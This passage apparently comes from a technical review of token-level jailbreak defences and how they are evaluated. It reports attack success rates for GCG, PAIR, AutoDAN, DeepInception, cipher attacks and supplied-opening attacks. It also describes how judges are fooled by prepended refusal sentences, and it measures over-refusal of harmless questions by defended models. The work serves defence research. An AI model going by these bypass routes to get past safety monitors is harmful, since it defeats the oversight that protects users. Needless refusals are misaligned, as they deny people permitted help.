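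The estimates are also poorly calibrated, with average errors of 0.13 to 0.20. The training method may be partly responsible, because it gives unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones to compensate for their rarity. With an ordinary version of the loss, this weighting would turn a true value of 0.90 into an estimate of 0.79. Choosing the threshold by experiment corrects for the effect on false interventions, but a defender still can't interpret a threshold of 0.5 as "at least an even chance of safety".

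Helpfulness on HH-RLHF fell from 50% at the 5% limit to 45% at the 45% limit. Part of that drop is intended, because under the judge's instructions, good advice to a thief counts as helpful. The filter also left far more responses unchanged than competing methods did, including Controlled Decoding and two other value-based methods, which changed every response.

A larger problem is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the training responses and judged the results. If it labels some kind of harm as safe, the filter will learn the same error and the test won't reveal it. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its labels by hand and agreed with 256, or 91%. The 9% disagreement is about as large as the improvement on HH-RLHF. Those errors need not all favour the filter, but a second, unrelated judge would have made the result much more convincing.

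Einbinder and colleagues also tested what happens when the estimates get worse. In theory, an error affects the threshold rule only if it pushes a token's value across $c$, whereas every error affects the Gibbs policy. Errors of at most $\eta$ shift at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the Gibbs policy's total probability from some tokens to others. For $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is 10% with $\lambda = 2$ and 46% with $\lambda = 10$. Under the threshold rule, no probability shifts if every token's value is more than 0.1 away from $c$, but the rule can do worse than the Gibbs policy if many values are close to $c$.

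The experiment added random noise to the estimates at every step. In the last column, the noise was twice as large as the estimates' normal variation over a response.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | Noise equal to normal variation | Noise twice normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, threshold | 93.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Controlled Decoding | 90.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, threshold | 93.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
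| PKU-SafeRLHF, Controlled Decoding | 79.5% | 82.5% | 79.5% |

Across three datasets and five noise levels, the threshold gave the higher harmlessness rate in 14 of 15 comparisons. The settings make this result less decisive. Controlled Decoding ran with $\lambda = 0.2$, which favours a perfectly safe token over a certainly harmful one by only 22%, while the threshold's limits on false interventions were between 45% and 85%. Noise also makes an estimate more likely to dip below the threshold at some point, so the filter may have stayed safe by intervening more often. Einbinder and colleagues report harmlessness under noise, but not how many safe responses the noisy filter changed.

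### Signals inside the model

Some defences check the hidden states for signs of harm without estimating a probability. In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of 200 prompts beginning with "How to", half of them harmful. They then applied it one token at a time to the responses of five models, including Vicuna-7B (2023) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (2024).

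A single token was a poor guide to where a response was heading. When a model refused a harmful request, the classifier placed the first few tokens of the refusal on the harmful side, presumably because their hidden states also carried information about the request, but over several tokens the states drifted towards the harmless side. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a defence needs to judge a response over many tokens. Their evidence is mainly plots, which show the drift but don't give error rates for judging by one token or by several.

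The RDS defence scores the most probable candidate tokens at every step and outputs the one that looks least harmful. This resembles a Gibbs policy with a very large $\lambda$, restricted to likely tokens. However, the score isn't a value function, because the classifier learned what harmful prompts look like and had no information about how responses end.

RDS worked well on plainly worded harmful requests. On XSTest, a set of harmful requests paired with harmless ones that sound similar, Vicuna-7B complied with 48 of 100 harmful requests without a defence and with none under RDS. But SafeDecoding also let none through there or on the other three sets of harmful requests. RDS matched it on one of those three sets, but let through one request on another and two on the third across the five models. Results on requests like these can't show whether judging every step helps against a jailbreak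 that turns harmful later.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, did test jailbreaks. They collected hidden states from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions and summarised each group by its centre and its spread. While a model writes, TrajGuard computes

$$r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{malicious}}$$

where each $d$ is the squared distance from the current hidden state to the centre of that group, measured relative to the group's spread. In one dimension, with centres at 0 and 4 and a spread of 1, a state at 1 scores $1 - 9 = -8$ and a state at 3 scores $9 - 1 = 8$. If both groups follow bell curves, $r$ is, apart from a constant, twice the logarithm of how much better the malicious group explains the state.

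Scores for single tokens are noisy, so TrajGuard averages them over the last eight tokens and eight of the model's layers, discards outliers, and blends the result with the previous score. If the blended score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a judge model reads the prompt and the partial response. The judge either ends the response or lets it continue. If it continues, the score resets. By default the judge is the defended model with different instructions.

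Liu and colleagues explain the approach with a pattern they call masking and unmasking. A jailbreak prompt can look much like an ordinary one, but the hidden states move towards the malicious group as the model starts to write the harmful details. In their plots, Vicuna-7B's states moved almost immediately, while those of Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) took more than 37 tokens.

They tested 12 attacks on 100 harmful requests. The table shows average success rates. Qwen3Guard, in the last column, checked only the prompts.

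| Model | No defence | TrajGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | 52% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 57% | 4% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) | 75% | 10% | 9% |
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 75% | 5% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues summarise this as an average defence rate of 95%. That figure includes the 35% of attacks that failed without a defence. TrajGuard stopped about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is still a strong result. The comparison with Qwen3Guard favours TrajGuard, since a filter that sees only the prompt cannot catch harm that appears only in the response. The scoring was also lenient towards the defences, because an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harmfulness score.

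Ciphers and DeepInception's nested stories remained the hardest cases. The success rate of cipher attacks fell from 16–41% to 10–19%. Replacing the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of these two attacks cut it further, to 4–10%. In the additional cases this caught, the hidden states had evidently contained some sign of the attack, but the default judge had classified the responses as safe.

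The judge is also the main reason TrajGuard raises few false alarms. On 250 XSTest questions that sound alarming but are harmless, Vicuna-7B refused 37% without any defence, and TrajGuard raised that by 1.5 percentage points. On 200 ordinary instructions, it added no refusals. When Liu and colleagues removed the judge and let the hidden-state score stop responses by itself, false alarms rose by 18.4 points.

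TrajGuard also tests the opposite setup, which drops the hidden-state score and calls the judge every 40 tokens. False alarms were the same as with the full system, but the added time per response rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. The hidden states are therefore most useful for deciding when to call the judge. The full system called it 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and at most 1.37 times per attack.

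*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that a model's internal signals of danger persist even after a jailbreak has worked. According to the paper, the model fails to refuse because its tendency to continue fluently overrides those signals. The proposed defence makes the signals explicit during generation.

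### How soon harm shows

ProbGuard decides after ten tokens, while TrajGuard typically raised an alarm after 18 to 33 and needed an average of 86 against DeepInception. This makes sense because TrajGuard raises an alarm only once the text resembles harmful material, whereas ProbGuard forecasts whether the model will comply, and much of that is already clear from the opening of a response. More text barely improved ProbGuard's forecasts, as the largest version's Brier score fell only from 0.017 after five tokens to 0.016 after twenty.

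An early forecast is most useful when the opening of a response shows whether the rest will be harmful. DeepInception's stories can begin with characters and scenery and turn harmful much later, so a well-calibrated forecast after ten tokens might put the risk at 30%. The defender must then decide whether that is enough to stop. If a harmful response is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, as in the earlier spoiler example, stopping is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 2%. Few of these predictors could support such a low threshold. With 16 sampled endings, a prefix with a 2% risk produces no unsafe example 72% of the time, and the usual calibration scores group all risks below 10% together.

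*PGuard* (2026), which monitors models that handle images as well as text, reports that, of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their length. That would let a system withhold most of the harmful text. The percentage leaves out unsafe responses that PGuard never detected, which are likely to include the ones that look innocent for longest. In a 1,000-token answer, the first 10% is 100 tokens, and a service that streams its answers will already have shown these to the user unless it holds them back.

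## How can one tell whether a stand-in works?

An evaluator who counts successful attacks does not know the attacker's goals any better than the defender does, so the evaluator also needs a stand-in for them. If the two stand-ins are similar, a defence can score well without preventing much harm.

### Counting refusal phrases

Xu and colleagues evaluated SafeDecoding mainly by searching responses for refusal phrases and counting every response without one as a successful attack. They started from an existing list and added phrases that particular models use, such as "I am not allowed to" for Guanaco. The list also includes "I do not", so a harmful story in which a character says "I do not trust him" would count as a refusal.

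Searching answers for refusal phrases is a circular way to measure SafeDecoding's success, because the method makes those same phrases more probable. A fake defence that put "I'm sorry" in front of every answer and changed nothing else would have a measured attack success rate of zero, although attackers would still get what they asked for.

The SafeDecoding tests also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), and these ratings show how far off the phrase count can be. All four rows below are for DeepInception, the nested-story attack. Retokenization is an alternative defence that splits the prompt's words into smaller pieces.

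| Model and defence | Attack success | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 100% → 0% | 3.62 → 1.08 |
| Guanaco, SafeDecoding | 100% → 2% | 4.34 → 2.54 |
| Dolphin, SafeDecoding | 100% → 100% | 3.04 → 3.60 |
| Llama-2, retokenization | 10% → 40% | 1.18 → 1.16 |

On Guanaco, the phrase search counted only 2% of responses as successful attacks, yet the average harm rating was 2.54. Even if those 2% all scored 5, the supposed refusals must have averaged 2.49. The average doesn't show how the harm was spread. It could mean that 39% of responses were extremely harmful and the rest harmless, or that nearly all were mildly harmful.

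The Llama-2 row shows the opposite error. Retokenization quadrupled the measured success rate while the harm rating stayed near its minimum, so the extra "successes" were probably harmless answers that contained no refusal phrase. On Vicuna the two measures agree, which is good evidence that SafeDecoding's results there are not just an artefact of the phrase search.

### Judges make mistakes too

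Many newer tests use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with the majority votes of human raters on 596 responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. Together they give the size of the error in a success rate:

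$$\frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{true successes}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it overstated the number of successes by 17%. Three general-purpose models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The count from the model with the lowest recall would have been less than 8% of the true number.

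Adding one refusal sentence before an unchanged harmful response also reversed the general-purpose judges' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time, so many of these judges would rate the fake defence highly as well. Harmless framing of this kind changed at most 6.7% of the trained classifier's verdicts, but attackers who could use its weights to search for a misleading string changed 21 of 30.

A judge can also make the opposite error with this kind of response, flagging a safe one as harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that take audio input, includes a human check of 500 of its judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative.

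False alarms matter most when a defence works well, because few true successes remain. Let $\pi$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and $b$ the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{reported rate} = a\pi + b(1 - \pi) \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\text{reported rate} - b}{a - b}$$

With *SARSteer*'s figures, $a$ is 98.4% and $b$ is 13.7%, so a true attack success rate of 2% would be measured as 15.4%. The second formula corrects this error, but only if $a$ and $b$ come from responses like the ones under test. A token-level defence changes how responses begin, which can change the judge's error rates, so an evaluator has to measure them again with the defence switched on.

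*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of judges using 6,442 human-verified samples. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overstated attack success. According to the paper, an attack can appear stronger only because the responses it produces trigger more false alarms.

Some judges rate how useful a response is to the attacker, which is closer to the definition of $\mathcal{H}$ than a yes-or-no verdict on safety. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0, for a refusal or unrelated reply, to 10, for a complete and direct answer to the malicious request. It compares 15 candidate judges with five human raters on 1,104 responses, half of them to ordinary questions. The best judge, Gemma 3 12B (2025), was off by 1.42 points on average, while the comparable figure for the human raters was 2.11.

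That is a respectable result, but picking the best of 15 judges on one set of responses probably makes the winner look slightly better than it is. The rubric doesn't cover whether an answer is correct, so detailed but useless instructions could score 10. Reš and colleagues also used this judge both to develop their defence, which inserts punctuation into prompts, and to test it. A defence developed this way may score well partly because of the judge's mistakes.

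### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Other researchers have rerun SafeDecoding, usually to compare it with their own methods. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, did so with a different judge and some newer models. The table shows attack success rates without and with SafeDecoding, followed by the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

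| Test | Vicuna-7B (2023) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | Qwen3-8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| PAIR | 76% → 4% | 10% → 8% | 26% → 16% |
| AutoDAN | 86% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 6% → 14% |
| Attacker supplies 10 tokens | 67% → 66% | 50% → 52% | 3% → 12% |
| Attacker supplies 40 tokens | 67% → 66% | 46% → 35% | 3% → 14% |
| Mathematics | 21.5% → 10.5% | 81.5% → 68.7% | 93.2% → 82.3% |

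The original Vicuna results replicate well, and so does the finding that SafeDecoding hardly helps Vicuna when the attacker writes the start of the response. More surprisingly, SafeDecoding made several attacks more successful against Qwen3, which already resisted most of them. Fine-tuning on a few dozen refusals may have produced an expert that was less safe than the model it was supposed to guide.

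SafeDecoding's protection depended heavily on the choice of expert. When Shen and colleagues gave it the small expert from their own method, GCG succeeded 92% of the time on Vicuna and PAIR 16%. With a full-size expert trained on examples that recover from a harmful opening, GCG succeeded 46% of the time and PAIR 62%. The full-size expert gave Vicuna no protection against supplied openings, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat it cut the success rate of those attacks from about 25% to between 6% and 8%. SafeDecoding's default settings may suit only the kind of expert its inventors used.

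SSD, which switches between shared and combined token lists, did worse in Shen and colleagues' rerun than in its inventors' tests. Attacks supplying ten tokens succeeded 26.4% of the time on Vicuna in the rerun, compared with 10.9% in the original tests. The attacks worked about equally well without a defence in both sets of tests, so a stronger attack doesn't explain the gap, though differences in the judge or the settings might.

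*Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also tested SafeDecoding against four attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2. All eight success rates exactly match those Xu and colleagues reported, even though the two studies used different judges. Xu and colleagues had published their attack prompts, and rerunning them would confirm that the code works but would not show whether the defence handles new prompts.

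Shen and colleagues and Tan and colleagues were both promoting competing methods, so they had little reason to find the best settings for SafeDecoding. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) had no competing method to promote in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They left out SafeDecoding because it requires fine-tuning, but they tested ROSE, which penalises the tokens a model prefers when prompted to misbehave. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse, without and with ROSE.

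| Model | Plain request | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) | 32.5% → 17.5% | 78% → 18% | 76% → 25.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | 1.5% → 1% | 39.5% → 30.5% | 1% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 9.5% → 17% | 58% → 14% | 71% → 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024) | 12% → 30% | not tested | not tested |

ROSE made the two Llama-3.1 models refuse plainly worded harmful requests less often. Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe responses are hard to bring out in these models. If a model refuses even under the reverse prompt, ROSE penalises the words of a refusal, which would make refusals less common. But Si and colleagues scored responses by searching for refusal phrases, so some of the extra non-refusals may have been harmless.

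### What the attacker knows

GCG prompts worked about as well as plain requests on both Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B when ROSE was on. Si and colleagues had made those prompts with ROSE off. ROSE evidently broke these particular prompts, but an attacker who searched for new ones with ROSE on might do much better.

Reš and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A defence-unaware attacker designs prompts for the undefended model. A defence-aware attacker knows that a certain kind of defence is active but not its exact rule. A rule-aware attacker, also called adaptive, knows the rule and can optimise against the complete system. A rule-aware attacker facing SafeDecoding would know the expert, the amplification strength $\alpha$ and the number of protected tokens $m$.

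Reš and colleagues tested their own defence only against the first kind of attacker. Most published results for token-level defences against jailbreaks also involve this kind of attacker, because the researchers used existing prompts or made new ones for the undefended model. Supplying the start of a response is a partial exception. It requires no knowledge of the defence, but an attacker who knew that SafeDecoding acts only on the first two tokens would naturally choose it. SafeDecoding's failures under this attack therefore give some idea of what a defence-aware attacker could achieve.

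Against backtranslation, a defence that checks complete drafts, the PAIR attack on Vicuna-13B succeeded about seven times as often once it could query the defended system. Tan and colleagues note that adaptive jailbreaks can still get past existing defences and often seriously weaken them.

Tan and colleagues suggest randomising their method's risk controls, much as Xu and colleagues proposed for SafeDecoding's $\alpha$ and $m$. Neither group tested the idea. A fair test would have to give attackers repeated attempts.

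### The cost to ordinary users

A defence can lower the attack success rate just by refusing more requests, so that rate means little without the rate of false refusals. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on methods that need no training. Twenty-two aimed to reduce unsafe output or jailbreaks, but few examined false refusals or the overhead of running the method.

Measured rates of over-refusal vary widely. Tan and colleagues report that Vicuna with SafeDecoding refused 62% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to sound alarming, and 100% of those in a similar set called OR-Bench. They don't list rates for the undefended model alongside these, but they do report that Vicuna refused 22% and 96% with a filter that blocks only gibberish-like prompts and so should rarely affect ordinary questions. The XSTest results therefore suggest that SafeDecoding makes the model refuse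 many more harmless questions. The OR-Bench results are of little use for judging SafeDecoding, because the model seems to have refused nearly everything even without it.

The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, can matter more than the defence. Si and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 40% of harmless XSTest questions without its default safety instructions and 91% with them. Two laboratories could easily disagree about a defence because only one of them kept those instructions.

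Counting refusal phrases can mislead here too. In an example from Tan and colleagues, someone asks how to shoot a goal in football. The model, using SafeDecoding, apologises, garbles the question and asks for clarification. A phrase search counts this as a refusal, although the reply looks more like confusion than excessive caution.

Tan and colleagues combine the two rates into one score:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{attack success rate}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{false refusal rate})$$

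A system that refuses everything scores 50%. Weighting the two kinds of mistake equally is a strong assumption, because the right balance depends on how common attackers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. In tests by Shen and colleagues, SafeDecoding reduced mathematics scores by 11 to 13 percentage points on all three models. That is a large loss for a method designed to change two tokens, though it fits the evidence that the opening of a response strongly affects a model's reasoning. Shen and colleagues also observed that changing token probabilities can make a model repeat a refusal many times, apparently because the change disturbs the token that ends a response. In one answer, Vicuna with SSD began to comply, stopped in the middle of a list and then repeated the same apology more than a dozen times.

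ROSE had a similar effect on a general-knowledge exam, where Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 45.4% to 28.5%. Llama 2's default safety instructions alone lowered the score to 28.4%, so the instructions that ROSE adds to the prompt may be responsible for the drop.

Users also have to wait longer. SafeDecoding adds only a few per cent to the time per token, but ROSE increased the average response time of Llama-2-7B from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds because it runs the model twice at each step. Tan and colleagues' method, which follows several possible responses at once, took 31.4 seconds on ordinary requests, compared with 22.8 without it, but was slightly faster than the undefended model on harmful ones. Timing a defence only on attacks could therefore hide the delay on ordinary requests.

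Si and colleagues conclude that these methods work only on models with public weights, because the methods need the model's token scores. But a company that runs a closed model can use them on that model.

### Testing a new stand-in

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems with a procedure like the following.

1. **Include some goals with a known answer.** Give the model a harmless secret, such as the ending of an unpublished detective novel, and instruct it not to reveal the secret. People can then check each response against the secret, although they still have to watch for hints and paraphrases. Use real harmful requests as well, since models may treat the two differently.
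2. **Test the judge with a fake defence.** Put a refusal sentence in front of the undefended model's finished responses and score them again. Any improvement is an error by the judge.
3. **Label a random sample by hand.** Do this separately for responses with and without the defence, hide from the raters which is which, and use the judge's error rates to correct each result. Report how harmful the worst responses were as well as the average.
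4. **Attack the complete system.** Start with existing jailbreaks and supplied openings, then let attackers optimise against the defence with full knowledge of its rule. State how many attempts they had. If none of 300 independent prompts succeeds, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1%.
5. **Test ordinary use under the same conditions.** Keep the system prompt fixed and run the undefended model on the same harmless questions, including alarming ones, mathematics and long answers. Report false refusals, answer quality and total waiting time separately.
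6. **Change one part at a time.** Replace the expert, the judge or the base model without retuning the rest, and have another group repeat the test with new prompts. If a small replacement removes the benefit, the stand-in probably depends on details of the original set-up.
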